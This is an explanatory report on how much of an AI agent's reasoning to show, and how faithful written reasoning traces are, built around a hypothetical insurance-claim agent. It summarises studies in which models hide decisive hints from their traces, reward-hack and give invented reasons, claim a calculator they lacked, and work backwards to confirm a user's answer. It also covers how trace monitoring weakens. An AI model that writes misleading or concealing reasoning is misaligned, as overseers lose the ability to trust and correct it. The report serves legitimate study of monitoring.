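# How much of an AI agent's reasoning to show, to whom, and for which tasks

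## What an AI agent can reveal about how it reached a result

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a task over several steps, with the help of tools such as search, code or email. The model only produces text, continuing everything written so far one fragment at a time. Ordinary software runs the search or sends the email specified in the model's text, then adds the result to the text that the model takes in next. The *Agent SDK overview*, part of the developer manual from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, similarly defines an agent as an application that plans its own steps and calls tools to complete a task. Agents can already browse the web, write and run code and work alongside other agents, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, and organisations may use them in high-stakes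 settings such as finance and critical infrastructure.

An agent may produce many pages of text and dozens of tool calls before it reports a result. The people who approve, are affected by, or later investigate that result often see only part of this material, chosen by the companies that build and run the agent. "Showing the reasoning" can mean sharing any of several different documents, and a customer may have no use for one that satisfies an engineer.

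### The agent loop

The manuals that software companies publish for their agents describe one basic cycle. In Anthropic's version, the software sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any earlier conversation. The model responds with text, a request to use a tool, or both. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a response with no tool request, which is the final answer. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same cycle for the coding agent of GitHub, a company that hosts software projects. On every pass, the model receives the full history, including all earlier tool calls and their results. This growing transcript serves as the agent's working memory, so it matters to anyone who wants to reconstruct a decision.

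Anthropic illustrates the cycle with a programmer who asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file. On the first pass, the agent runs the tests, and three fail. On the second, it opens the two relevant files. On the third, it edits one file and reruns the tests, which all pass. In its fourth response, the agent requests no tools and reports the fix in one sentence. The programmer needs to see the earlier passes to check that the agent ran the tests, and otherwise has to take the report on trust.

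Many models also write text for themselves, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they call a tool or give an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a much-endorsed paper by researchers from OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations, argues that because the trace is in human language, overseers can search it for signs of planned misbehaviour, though they will miss some. But the trace may not be visible to anyone. In Anthropic's toolkit, a setting controls whether the developer who builds the agent receives the text of the trace.

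On a long task, an agent's answer may depend on material that is no longer in its transcript, or never was. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when a transcript approaches the limit, Anthropic's software replaces the older part with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early on. An agent can also delegate part of a job to a second agent, and only the second agent's final response enters the first agent's transcript. In both cases, a complete account of how the agent reached its answer has to draw on records that the software kept separately.

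### A travel-insurance claim

The running example here is a hypothetical travel insurer that uses an agent to assess claims. A claims handler on its staff approves or rejects what the agent recommends. A traveller claims €140 for a hotel room after an airline cancelled her evening flight.

The model's trace begins with a note that it needs the policy wording, and the agent calls a search tool. The search returns clause 7, under which the insurer pays up to €200 for a hotel if an airline cancels a flight and the next available seat leaves more than twelve hours after the original departure. The insurer deducts anything the traveller has recovered from someone else. A second tool call extracts the date and the amount from the receipt. A third fetches the airline's record, which shows that the flight scheduled for 18:40 was cancelled and that the next available seat was at 09:15 the following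 morning. The agent then recommends payment of €140.

The data behind that recommendation are the clause, the receipt and the airline record. The agent can name them or, better, link to them, so that the handler can open the receipt and compare. The logic is the argument that connects them. The time from 18:40 to 09:15 is fourteen hours and thirty-five minutes, which is more than twelve; the receipt is for that night; and €140 is under the limit, so clause 7 applies. The handler can check each step against the documents in a minute or two.

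The recommendation also assumes that nobody else has refunded the traveller. This matters under clause 7, and the assumption could be wrong because airlines sometimes pay for hotel rooms themselves. None of the three tools could check. An assumption like this is harder to reveal than data or logic because the record has no entry for an enquiry the agent never made.

A list of sources helps a little. *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter in Google PAIR's design guidebook, recommends telling users what data a system uses, partly so that they notice when they know something important that the system lacks. Its example is a running app that shows a warning, after six in the evening, that its route recommendations include no street-light data. The equivalent for the claim would be a line such as "No information on refunds from the airline". Without it, the handler has to notice what is missing from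 a list of three documents that all look in order.

### What there is to show

| What a reader may see | Who or what produces it | In the insurance claim |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The model, usually before it acts; it may revise the plan along the way | Find the clause, read the receipt, check the flight |
| Reasoning trace | The model, as it works | Several pages of working, with a false start over which clause applies |
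| Reasoning summary | Usually a second model, which condenses the trace; readers see the summary in its place | Two or three sentences on the delay and the limit |
| Action log | The software around the model, which records tool calls, inputs, results, files and times | Three calls, each with its time and result |
| Cited sources | The model selects them, or software attaches the documents that the tools returned | Clause 7, the receipt, the airline record |
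| Stated confidence | The model writes a word or a figure, or software calculates one | "High confidence", or "9 of 10 runs recommended payment" |
| After-the-fact explanation | A model or a person, once the answer exists | A letter that tells the traveller why the insurer paid |

Software compiles the action log as the calls run, so its accuracy does not depend on what the model writes about its own work. But the log contains no reasons, so it can show that the agent fetched the airline record but not whether or how the record affected the recommendation. The plan and the trace do include reasons, but the model writes them, and experiments have found that such explanations can be misleading.

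"Confidence" can mean either a figure the model writes, such as "90% sure", or a measure of how often its answers agree when software runs the same problem several times. A handler who sees only "90%" cannot tell which it is. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six formats on readers, including one with an agreement score. The paper also distinguishes the trace from the form in which a reader sees it, since a company can present reasoning as a chain of steps, a plan followed by its execution, or a series of smaller problems with their solutions.

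Some of these items are available while the agent works and others only afterwards. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies largely about military operations, distinguishes a real-time display of a system's actions from a later explanation of the reasons for them. The committee thinks people under time pressure base their decisions mainly on the display, while explanations mostly help them understand the system better next time. A claims handler has time to use both, but someone watching an agent send payments one after another may not.

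The table omits the agent's goal, its stored memory and the safety rules that constrained it. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recommends disclosing these too. Its principle is that the relevant people should be able to observe anything that can influence what the agent does later, with some of it withheld where privacy or security requires.

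### Faithful, understandable, useful

Discussions of transparency often conflate three questions about an account of reasoning: whether it is faithful, whether readers can understand it, and whether it helps them decide well.

Faithfulness is how far a stated account of reasoning reflects the factors that produced the answer. Suppose the agent would have recommended paying any claim under €150, whatever the documents contained. An account that cites clause 7 would then be unfaithful, even though clause 7 applies and the insurer owes the money. The handler would make the right decision on this claim but have a wrong idea of what the agent will do with the next one.

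Such a gap was less likely in some older systems. MYCIN, an early medical expert system that the National Academies committee discusses, worked from explicit rules, and its explanation was essentially a trace of the rules it had applied. A language model produces its answer through a very large numerical calculation, and the reasoning trace is text that this calculation produces along the way. Explanations like MYCIN's still had critics. The committee borrows the word "soliloquies" for accounts that set out a system's entire reasoning process. At best, these accounts give people more than they want, and at worst, they rely on ways of reasoning that people do not understand.

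An account is understandable if its reader can follow it and perhaps predict what the system would do with a slightly different case. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, treats understandability and faithfulness as separate principles of explainable AI, which it calls "meaningful" and "explanation accuracy". A readable sentence can give a false impression of what affected the result. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) compares two similar sentences from a model's work on a geometry problem, both about checking for a mistake. The first left the model's chance of reaching its final answer unchanged, and the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

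Reasoning text that helps a model can be hard for people to understand. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained models on several styles of reasoning trace and found that the long traces from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, produced the best performance. Their 100 participants rated those traces the least interpretable and gave them 4.59 out of 5 for mental effort.

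An account is useful if it helps people accept sound results and catch faulty ones. Any test of this has to include cases where the system is wrong, because otherwise an account that merely persuades will look helpful. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations made people more willing to accept answers, whether or not the answers were correct.

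An account can pass the first two tests and fail the third. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. The model multiplied features such as floor area by fixed weights and added up the results. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the model's prediction. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

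The display of the weights was faithful because the weights are the whole model. It was also understandable, at least when the model had only two features, since people who saw that version were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed the model no more closely than other participants did, although its predictions were generally better than their own. The researchers also included two odd apartments, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, that the model priced too high. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct the error.

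The researchers suspected information overload. In their last experiment, they added a line of text that pointed out the unusual apartments, and the difference essentially disappeared. The participants were laypeople pricing apartments with a formula, and a handful of weights is very different from an agent's trace. Still, the result suggests that one line about the missing refund information might help the insurance claim handler more than the full trace would.

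A company cannot find out which account of an agent's reasoning is useful by asking readers which they like. In a study by Lim and colleagues, the 50 participants preferred reasoning in the form of plans and subproblems, but plainer step-by-step chains were better for finding errors the researchers had planted.

### Who reads the account, and what depends on it

An account that is useful to one person may be useless to another, so deciding how much to show has to start with the audience, meaning a group of people who need the account for the same purpose. Developers and operators build and run the agent. For the insurance claim, they are the engineers who want to know why the agent misread a receipt or called the wrong tool. End users, such as the claims handler, work with the agent directly. The people affected bear the consequences and may never see the agent. In this case, the traveller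 wants to know why the insurer refused her claim and how to contest the decision. Auditors and regulators check from outside whether the insurer followed its policy and the law, perhaps months later and across thousands of claims.

Raza and colleagues count auditors and regulators separately, which gives five groups. They propose that every group's view should come from one shared record, with detail and access varying by group. They note that a technically complete trace may be useless to an end user who wants redress. The groups can overlap. If the insurer lets the traveller deal with the agent herself, she is both its end user and the person affected.

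Task criticality is how much harm a wrong result can do, given the size of the harm, whether it can be reversed, and the chance of catching the error in time. A mistaken payment of €140 is small, the insurer can ask for the money back, and a routine audit may well find it. But if the same agent, running the same loop, wrongly refuses a request to pay for emergency surgery abroad, the traveller could die, and the hospital may need an answer within hours.

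Criticality also depends on what the agent can do. The AI Security Institute notes that potential harm grows with an agent's access as well as with the stakes of the setting. People have less chance to catch an error when an agent sends payments itself than when it makes recommendations to a handler. Product designers already adjust explanations to the stakes in small ways. Google PAIR suggests that a navigation app may not need to explain its arrival time for a daily commute, but that it should tell someone heading to an airport that its traffic data refresh only once an hour.

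## Whether the written reasoning matches the computation that produced the answer

The trace for the insurance agent's €140 recommendation may not describe the numerical calculation that produced the recommendation. In the trace, the model finds the clause, measures the delay and compares it with twelve hours. The model may have written "the delay is over twelve hours, so clause 7 applies" because that comparison determined the recommendation, or because similar sentences tend to come before a recommendation to pay.

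The trace can still affect the answer. Each sentence the model writes becomes input to every later calculation, so a written step can hold an intermediate result, as paper does for a person doing long division. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, describe the trace as a larger workspace that lets a model do computations it otherwise could not.

Suppose someone edited the agent's trace so that it put the delay at nine hours. If the agent then recommended refusal, its answer depended on that figure. If it still recommended payment, the sentence about the delay was only a justification for an answer reached some other way. A reader cannot tell these cases apart, because the original sentence is the same in both. Researchers therefore have to change the question, the trace or the model's internal activity to see whether the answer changes.

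### How a model added 36 and 59

The clearest example of a mismatch comes from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, while it did simple tasks. The raw numbers inside a model mean little to a person, so the researchers built a substitute that roughly reproduces the model's internal activity using 30 million "features". Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 6. The researchers then graphed which features influenced which on the way to an answer. Because the graph describes the substitute, they tested their main conclusions by suppressing features in the original model and checking whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

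For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel calculations. One estimated the size of the result by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other found only the last digit, using the apparently memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together, the two calculations point to 95, the model's answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had reached its answer. It replied with the method taught in schools, saying that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for the model's answer showed the same estimate and the same last-digit lookup as before. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to add, and nothing in training tied the explanation to the calculation. It learned to explain addition by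 imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add because training strengthened whatever internal calculation gave the right output.

The model gave its explanation about carrying the 1 after it had already answered. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so it might be more accurate. Lindsey and colleagues examined three short traces and found that one matched the model's computation. In that trace, the model wrote out steps for finding the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as the steps implied.

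The other two problems required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot calculate directly. In one trace, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none. The graph showed no sign of any real calculation, although the researchers could not rule out one that their method missed. In the other, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The step after finding the cosine was to multiply it by 5, and the graph showed the model working backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and writing the result, 0.8, as the cosine. The written trace looked like an ordinary calculation that confirmed the user's answer. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the trace ended at the new number. The same change did not have this effect on the square root, which the model always computed correctly.

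These examples prove that mismatches exist, but not how common they are. The researchers say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published the successes. Estimating how often mismatches occur requires a test that takes less work per question, so that it can be run on thousands of them.

### Planting a hint

The easier test is to add something to the question that shouldn't affect the answer, see whether the answer changes, and then check whether the trace mentions the addition. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with multiple-choice questions. In one version, they rearranged the options in the worked examples so that the correct one was always in the same place. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that place even when it was wrong. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*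 that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks and that the written explanations never mentioned the rearrangement. According to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the result rules out a simple causal picture in which the question shapes the trace and the trace alone determines the answer.

In 2025, Anthropic applied the test to its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and to DeepSeek R1, which both write long traces before answering. The researchers asked each question first without a hint, then with a hint that pointed to either the correct option or a wrong one. When the hint influenced the answer, they checked whether the model had disclosed this in its trace.

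There were six types of hint. Three were fairly innocent: a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, a claim that the model had chosen A before, and a visual pattern that singled A out. A fourth was fake metadata that contained the answer. The two more worrying hints were a snippet of grading code that gave the answer away, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, along with the answer and a note that the model was free to use it or not.

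A fair score also has to allow for chance, because any change to the wording may change a model's answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each, and the hint always points to an option the model did not choose the first time. With the hint, 40 answers move to the hinted option and 10 move to one of the other two. If accidental changes are equally likely to land on any of the three, about 5 of the 40 were probably accidental too, which leaves about 35 caused by the hint. If 14 traces mention the hint, the raw score is 14 out of 40, or 35%, and the corrected score is 14 out of 35, or 40%.

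Averaged over all types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the class of hints that included the unauthorised access message, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. Traces that left the hint out were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it to be brief. A company that treats a long trace as a sign of openness could therefore be badly wrong.

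In a further experiment, Anthropic trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing the wrong answer indicated by the hint. Exploiting the hint in this way is a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The models learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hints in their traces less than 2% of the time. Often they gave an invented reason instead. One medical question asked which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and the hint indicated fish. In its trace, the model argued at length for fish and never mentioned the hint.

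Anthropic acknowledges that quizzes with planted hints are artificial and that the researchers tested models from only two companies. It also acknowledges that the questions were not hard enough to force the models to rely on their written reasoning, which is an important limitation.

### Different scores for the same model

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on a much larger scale, with 12 models whose weights are public. The 498 questions came from MMLU, a broad set of academic exam questions, and GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints modelled on Anthropic's. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer.

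The five hints that consisted of added text caused 10,276 such switches, in roughly a third of the runs. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer. It decided that 7,161 did, for an overall score of 69.7%. Individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference, and typical trace length had no consistent link to the score.

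But Young also scored the same traces with a keyword search, using a panel of three other models for unclear cases. This method accepted 8,485 traces, or 82.6%. The two methods differed most on the professor hint, where the keyword method accepted 97.3% of traces and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted only 53.9%. A trace that mentions the professor and then argues for the same option on other grounds passes a keyword search, but a stricter judge may reject it for hiding the professor's influence. Qwen3.5-27B's overall score was 68.3% under one method and 98.9% under the other.

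DeepSeek R1 has been through several of these tests, with very different results. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* reports that R1 described the influence of a cue in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the long trace. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave R1 logic puzzles with hints that they class as harmful or helpful.

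| Test of DeepSeek R1 | What the researchers planted | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Six types of hint, averaged | 39% |
| *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* | A cue that influenced the answer | 59% |
| Young | Five types of text hint, worded more explicitly | 74.8% |
| Cornish and Rogers | A strong harmful hint | 94.6% |
| Cornish and Rogers | Helpful hints | Under 2% |

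Young offers three likely reasons for the difference from Anthropic's 39%: more explicit hints, possible updates to R1 in the meantime, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Results vary so widely that it makes little sense to call a model "75% faithful" without specifying the type of hint and the judge. Still, in every test, R1's traces regularly left out some influences. Cornish and Rogers also found that R1 rechecked its answers less often when given helpful hints, which suggests that the hints affected its work even when they didn't appear in the trace.

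The type of hint is probably the most useful detail for anyone who deploys an agent. In Young's experiment, models acknowledged the two rule-breaking hints, about grading and unauthorised access, in their traces nearly 80% of the time, but acknowledged the claim that they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time. Social pressure of this kind is common in ordinary work. A traveller might write that another handler has already agreed to pay, and the agent might then justify payment under clause 7 without mentioning the remark in its trace. The insurer can test for this by rerunning a few hundred old claims with such a remark added, counting how many recommendations change, and reading the traces of those that do.

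It should also check what reaches the handler. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of traces contained an acknowledgement of the hint, but only about 28.6% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Someone who saw only that model's answers would have had no warning about the hint, although its traces usually contained one.

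### When the answer needs the written steps

Hint tests check whether a trace mentions a particular influence, while other tests check whether the trace itself influences the answer. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut some traces short, inserted mistakes into others or reworded them, and then had the model answer from the altered version. If the answer stays the same after half the reasoning is removed, the model did not need that half. According to Young, their main finding was that the effect varied a great deal from task to task, so the same model could depend on its trace for one kind of question and hardly at all for another.

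Mistakes that occur naturally also suggest that the written reasoning can differ from the computation behind the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that gives the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13. A few lines later, the trace uses 13 without any written correction, and the final answer is right. Following the written steps would have led to a wrong answer, so the model must have obtained 13 in some other way.

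In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how a question's difficulty affects the match between a model's written reasoning and its computation. They stopped R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at many points in each trace and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They used a probe, a small program trained to predict the answer from the model's internal activity. They also cut the trace short and made the model answer at once, as in Lanham's test, and they gave the partial trace to another model, which could read only the text. If the probe can predict the answer long before the other model can, the first model has in effect settled on an answer while its written reasoning still reads as undecided.

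On the MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe could usually predict the answer near the start of the trace, before the reader could. On the harder GPQA questions, the probe started out much less accurate and improved as the trace went on. The researchers measured the mismatch as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the reader's did, so a value near zero means that the two improved at about the same rate. For R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. GPT-OSS showed a smaller contrast, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so its text lagged behind its internal activity even on the harder questions.

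*Reasoning Theater* also found that passages where the model writes that it should reconsider appeared almost entirely in traces where the probe recorded large internal shifts. This suggests that the passages are more than a habit of style. But the results were inconsistent on whether the written change of mind came at the same point as the internal one. A reader can take such a passage as a sign that the question was difficult for the model, but not as a reliable marker of when or why it changed its mind.

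Even a trace that affects the answer may continue after the model has settled on it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models from several families typically move from temporary guesses to a stable answer suddenly, often in a single step and well before the trace ends. The later steps don't change the probability of that answer. Stopping traces at this point shortened them by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. The later text may be true, and a handler could still check it against the documents, but it played no part in producing the answer.

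All of this supports the best argument for reading traces, which is that they are most informative when the model cannot do without them. METR, an organisation that evaluates dangerous capabilities in AI models, gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). Some clues were so complicated that a model had to write out its reasoning to use them. In those cases, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that the model was using the clue. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes the same point about tasks in general, arguing that when a task is difficult enough, the model has to reveal the steps because writing them out is a necessary part of the computation.

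This seems to conflict with Anthropic's results, in which traces were less likely to mention the hint on harder questions. The likely explanation is that a model can copy a hint such as "the answer is A" without working through the question, however hard it is, whereas METR's clues were hard to use. The important factor is therefore how much work it takes to exploit the influence an overseer is worried about, which can be very little even in a demanding task.

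For the insurer, traces are therefore probably least reliable where bias is most likely. An agent needs no written steps to favour a polite traveller or to distrust one who writes poor English, so its trace could easily omit either influence. It would have much more trouble hiding a long calculation, such as dividing a hospital bill between three overlapping policies. But such hiding gets easier as models become able to do more without writing anything down, a trend that *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) says already casts doubt on the future of trace monitoring.

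### Whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful

Barez and colleagues argue that a reasoning trace does not by itself explain a model's answer. They say a faithful explanation must meet three conditions: its steps must be sound reasoning, the answer must depend on those steps, and the explanation must include every cause that matters. A statement fails the second condition if someone can replace it with its opposite and get the same answer. A trace that leaves out a hint that decided the answer fails the third. They worry that many researchers assume traces do explain answers. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning traces, they estimate that 244 presented the traces as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 medical papers.

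Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an account that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false, because a model's calculation involves a huge number of parallel operations and any account in sentences has to leave most of them out. They compare the hint test to a test of reporting, since it shows whether the model mentions one known influence but not whether the rest of the trace reflects how the model reached its answer.

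To support this, they ran other tests on traces that had failed the hint test. One replaced the whole trace with three dots to see whether the answer changed. Another retrained the model to forget a single step and checked whether its answer changed. By the retraining test, at least half of the failed traces from the smallest Llama model contained a step that mattered. This test is lenient, because one such step is enough for the whole trace to pass. When the hint was a professor's opinion, replacing the trace with dots changed the answer in about 20% to 40% of cases for that model and usually in fewer than 20% for the other two, so most of the answers did not need the trace.

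Zaman and Srivastava also generated many traces for the same question and calculated the chance that at least one in a group of 16 would mention the hint. For one model, this chance reached nearly 90% with the professor hint, and they conclude that many omissions reflect a lack of space. The result supports that conclusion less than it seems to, because a group of 16 would reach about 90% even if each trace had only an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, and the claims handler sees only one trace. Extra attempts made little difference with two less conspicuous hints.

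Their most interesting experiment separates two ways a hint can affect an answer. Let *x* be the plain question and *x<sub>h</sub>* the question with the hint. Let *c* be the trace the model wrote without the hint and *c<sub>h</sub>* the trace it wrote with it. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when it is given *x* and *c*. The direct effect, *p*(*x<sub>h</sub>*, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*), is the change in that probability when the hint is added to the question but the trace stays the same. The indirect effect, *p*(*x*, *c<sub>h</sub>*) − *p*(*x*, *c*), is the change when the question stays plain but the trace is the one written with the hint. The researchers average both effects over many questions.

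Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hinted answer has a probability of 10% when the model is given the plain question and the trace it wrote for that question. Adding the hint to the question but keeping the same trace raises the probability to 30%, a direct effect of 20 percentage points. Keeping the plain question but replacing the trace with one the model wrote after seeing the hint raises the probability from 10% to 40%, an indirect effect of 30 points. This second trace never mentions the hint, but it still moves the model towards the hinted answer because the hint slanted its arguments.

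With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for every model and task they tested, so the traces helped produce the answers and weren't merely justifications written for show. The direct effect was generally larger when fake metadata gave the answer away. This makes sense, because a model that already has the answer depends less on an argument to reach it.

But a slanted argument can cause an answer and still mislead a reader. If the agent reads clause 7 more generously because of a remark in the traveller's letter, its recommendation may depend on every step in the trace, and the handler still won't learn about the remark. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues do not expect a trace to match the internal computation one to one. In the 2026 version of their paper, which adds models trained to reason at length, Zaman and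 Srivastava say that they do not claim all traces are faithful, only that a missing hint does not prove a trace unfaithful. They still disagree about which omissions matter, and that depends on the reader's purpose. A handler needs to know about a remark that turned a refusal into a payment, but not how a model looks up the last digit of a sum.

### What checks from inside the model can add

Readers often cannot tell from the text alone whether a hint changed the model's answer. If the hint points to B and the model answers B, with a good argument and no mention of the hint, it might have chosen B anyway. Mirtaheri and Belkin tried to separate these cases by training probes on the model's internal activity. They ran each question with and without a hint, so they knew when the hint had changed the answer, and trained the probes to recognise those cases. They removed traces that explicitly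 mentioned the hint and compared the probes with GPT-5 nano, a small language model that read the full trace.

A probe applied at the end of the trace was better than GPT-5 nano at detecting whether a hint had changed the answer. A probe applied before the model had written anything predicted this about as well as GPT-5 nano did with the whole trace. In two of the three models, a probe at the end of the trace could also identify which option the hint had favoured more than 86% of the time, though the trace never stated it. This was true even when the model had resisted the hint, so finding the hint inside a model does not show that it affected the answer.

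The same approach works for decisions about tools, which bear more directly on agents. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a simple probe could predict with high confidence whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before the trace began. They then altered the model's internal activity to push it towards the opposite decision. This reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the set of tasks, and the model often justified the new choice in its trace instead of resisting it. In the insurance claim, the agent might explain at length why it should look up the airline record, when it had in effect decided to do so before writing the first sentence. Whether the agent then does what it wrote is a separate question, for which the action log is better evidence.

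These methods are promising but still far from routine use. Mirtaheri and Belkin worked with small models, and GPT-5 nano is not a strong baseline. A probe also detects only what someone has trained it to detect. The researchers could label their examples because they had planted the hints themselves, but nobody has such labels for an influence they do not yet suspect. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their cosine examples, where they already had a clear idea of what the graph might show.

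An insurer that rents a closed model over the internet also can't attach a probe, because it receives only text, so it depends on the developer to run such checks and report the results. If the model's weights were public, the insurer could hire someone to run them. The handler would need only a brief warning that the traveller's letter may have influenced the recommendation, provided that somebody had first tested how often such warnings were right.

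## How model design and training change what the written reasoning shows

Traces are most informative when a model cannot solve the problem without writing out its steps. How developers build and train the model partly determines how often that happens. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned in 2025 that the chance to read a model's reasoning "may be fragile" and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Its authors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which are among the developers the recommendation addresses.

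Researchers now track two properties that affect how much a trace can reveal. One is how hard a problem the model can solve without writing any steps. If it can do a whole task this way, its trace may be empty or irrelevant. The other is controllability, which is how well the model can follow instructions about what its trace contains, such as to avoid a certain word. A model that does this well could leave out something that affected its answer.

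Both properties rose sharply in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, which includes results from both OpenAI and the AI Security Institute.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (earlier model) | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of competition maths problem that the model solves half the time without written steps (AI Security Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
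| Traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (text fragments) that obey an instruction about their content (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Samples that obey a constraint on the trace (AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and the use of data generated by other models. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved models' ability to reason without written steps, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase their control over the trace. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up.

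### Solving problems without written steps

The AI Security Institute measured the first property by having models answer competition maths problems without any written reasoning. The minutes in the table are human working time. Astra's figure of 30.9 minutes, more than eight times Sol's, means it solved about half of the problems that would take a person that long.

The institute cautioned that the estimate may be too high because some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. It also had little time, completed no agentic tests of monitorability, and made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability. Competition problems are also unusual in having a short statement and a single right answer. An insurance agent that needs the airline's record still has to call a tool to get it, which leaves an entry in the action log.

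The institute's later work, however, supports the same conclusion. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Pretraining probably explains much of this. In this first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a vast amount of text, and developers measure its success by its perplexity. If the model gives a probability of *p<sub>i</sub>* to the fragment that actually comes next at position *i*, its perplexity over *N* fragments is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p<sub>i</sub>*). A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, which would fall to 4 if the probability rose to one in four.

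OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without written steps. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation and asks all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. One plausible reason is that ordinary text often gives results without showing the working. To predict the figure after "the total comes to", a model has to do the addition internally. If that is right, developers can't easily give up lower perplexity to keep traces informative, because lowering it is the purpose of pretraining.

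General progress may not explain the whole jump. The LessWrong essay *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that Astra's overall ability would have put it at 5 to 9 minutes, and infers that something else must have changed. That is a guess from a trend line, and if test problems leaked into the training data, that would explain some of the gap too.

OpenAI also examined Astra's traces from conditions where nobody had encouraged it to hide anything. A second model read only the trace and answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The score is the rate at which this reader detects the behaviour when it is present, multiplied by the rate at which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. A reader that detects 80% of real cases and correctly rules out 90% of the others scores 0.72, while one that always gives the same answer scores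 zero.

Astra's traces scored lower than Sol's at most lengths. Much of the difference arose because Astra's traces were shorter, often lacking the evidence the reader needed, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. A short trace may mean only that the model had little need to write, so a claims handler should not infer from it that the case was simple or that the agent considered little.

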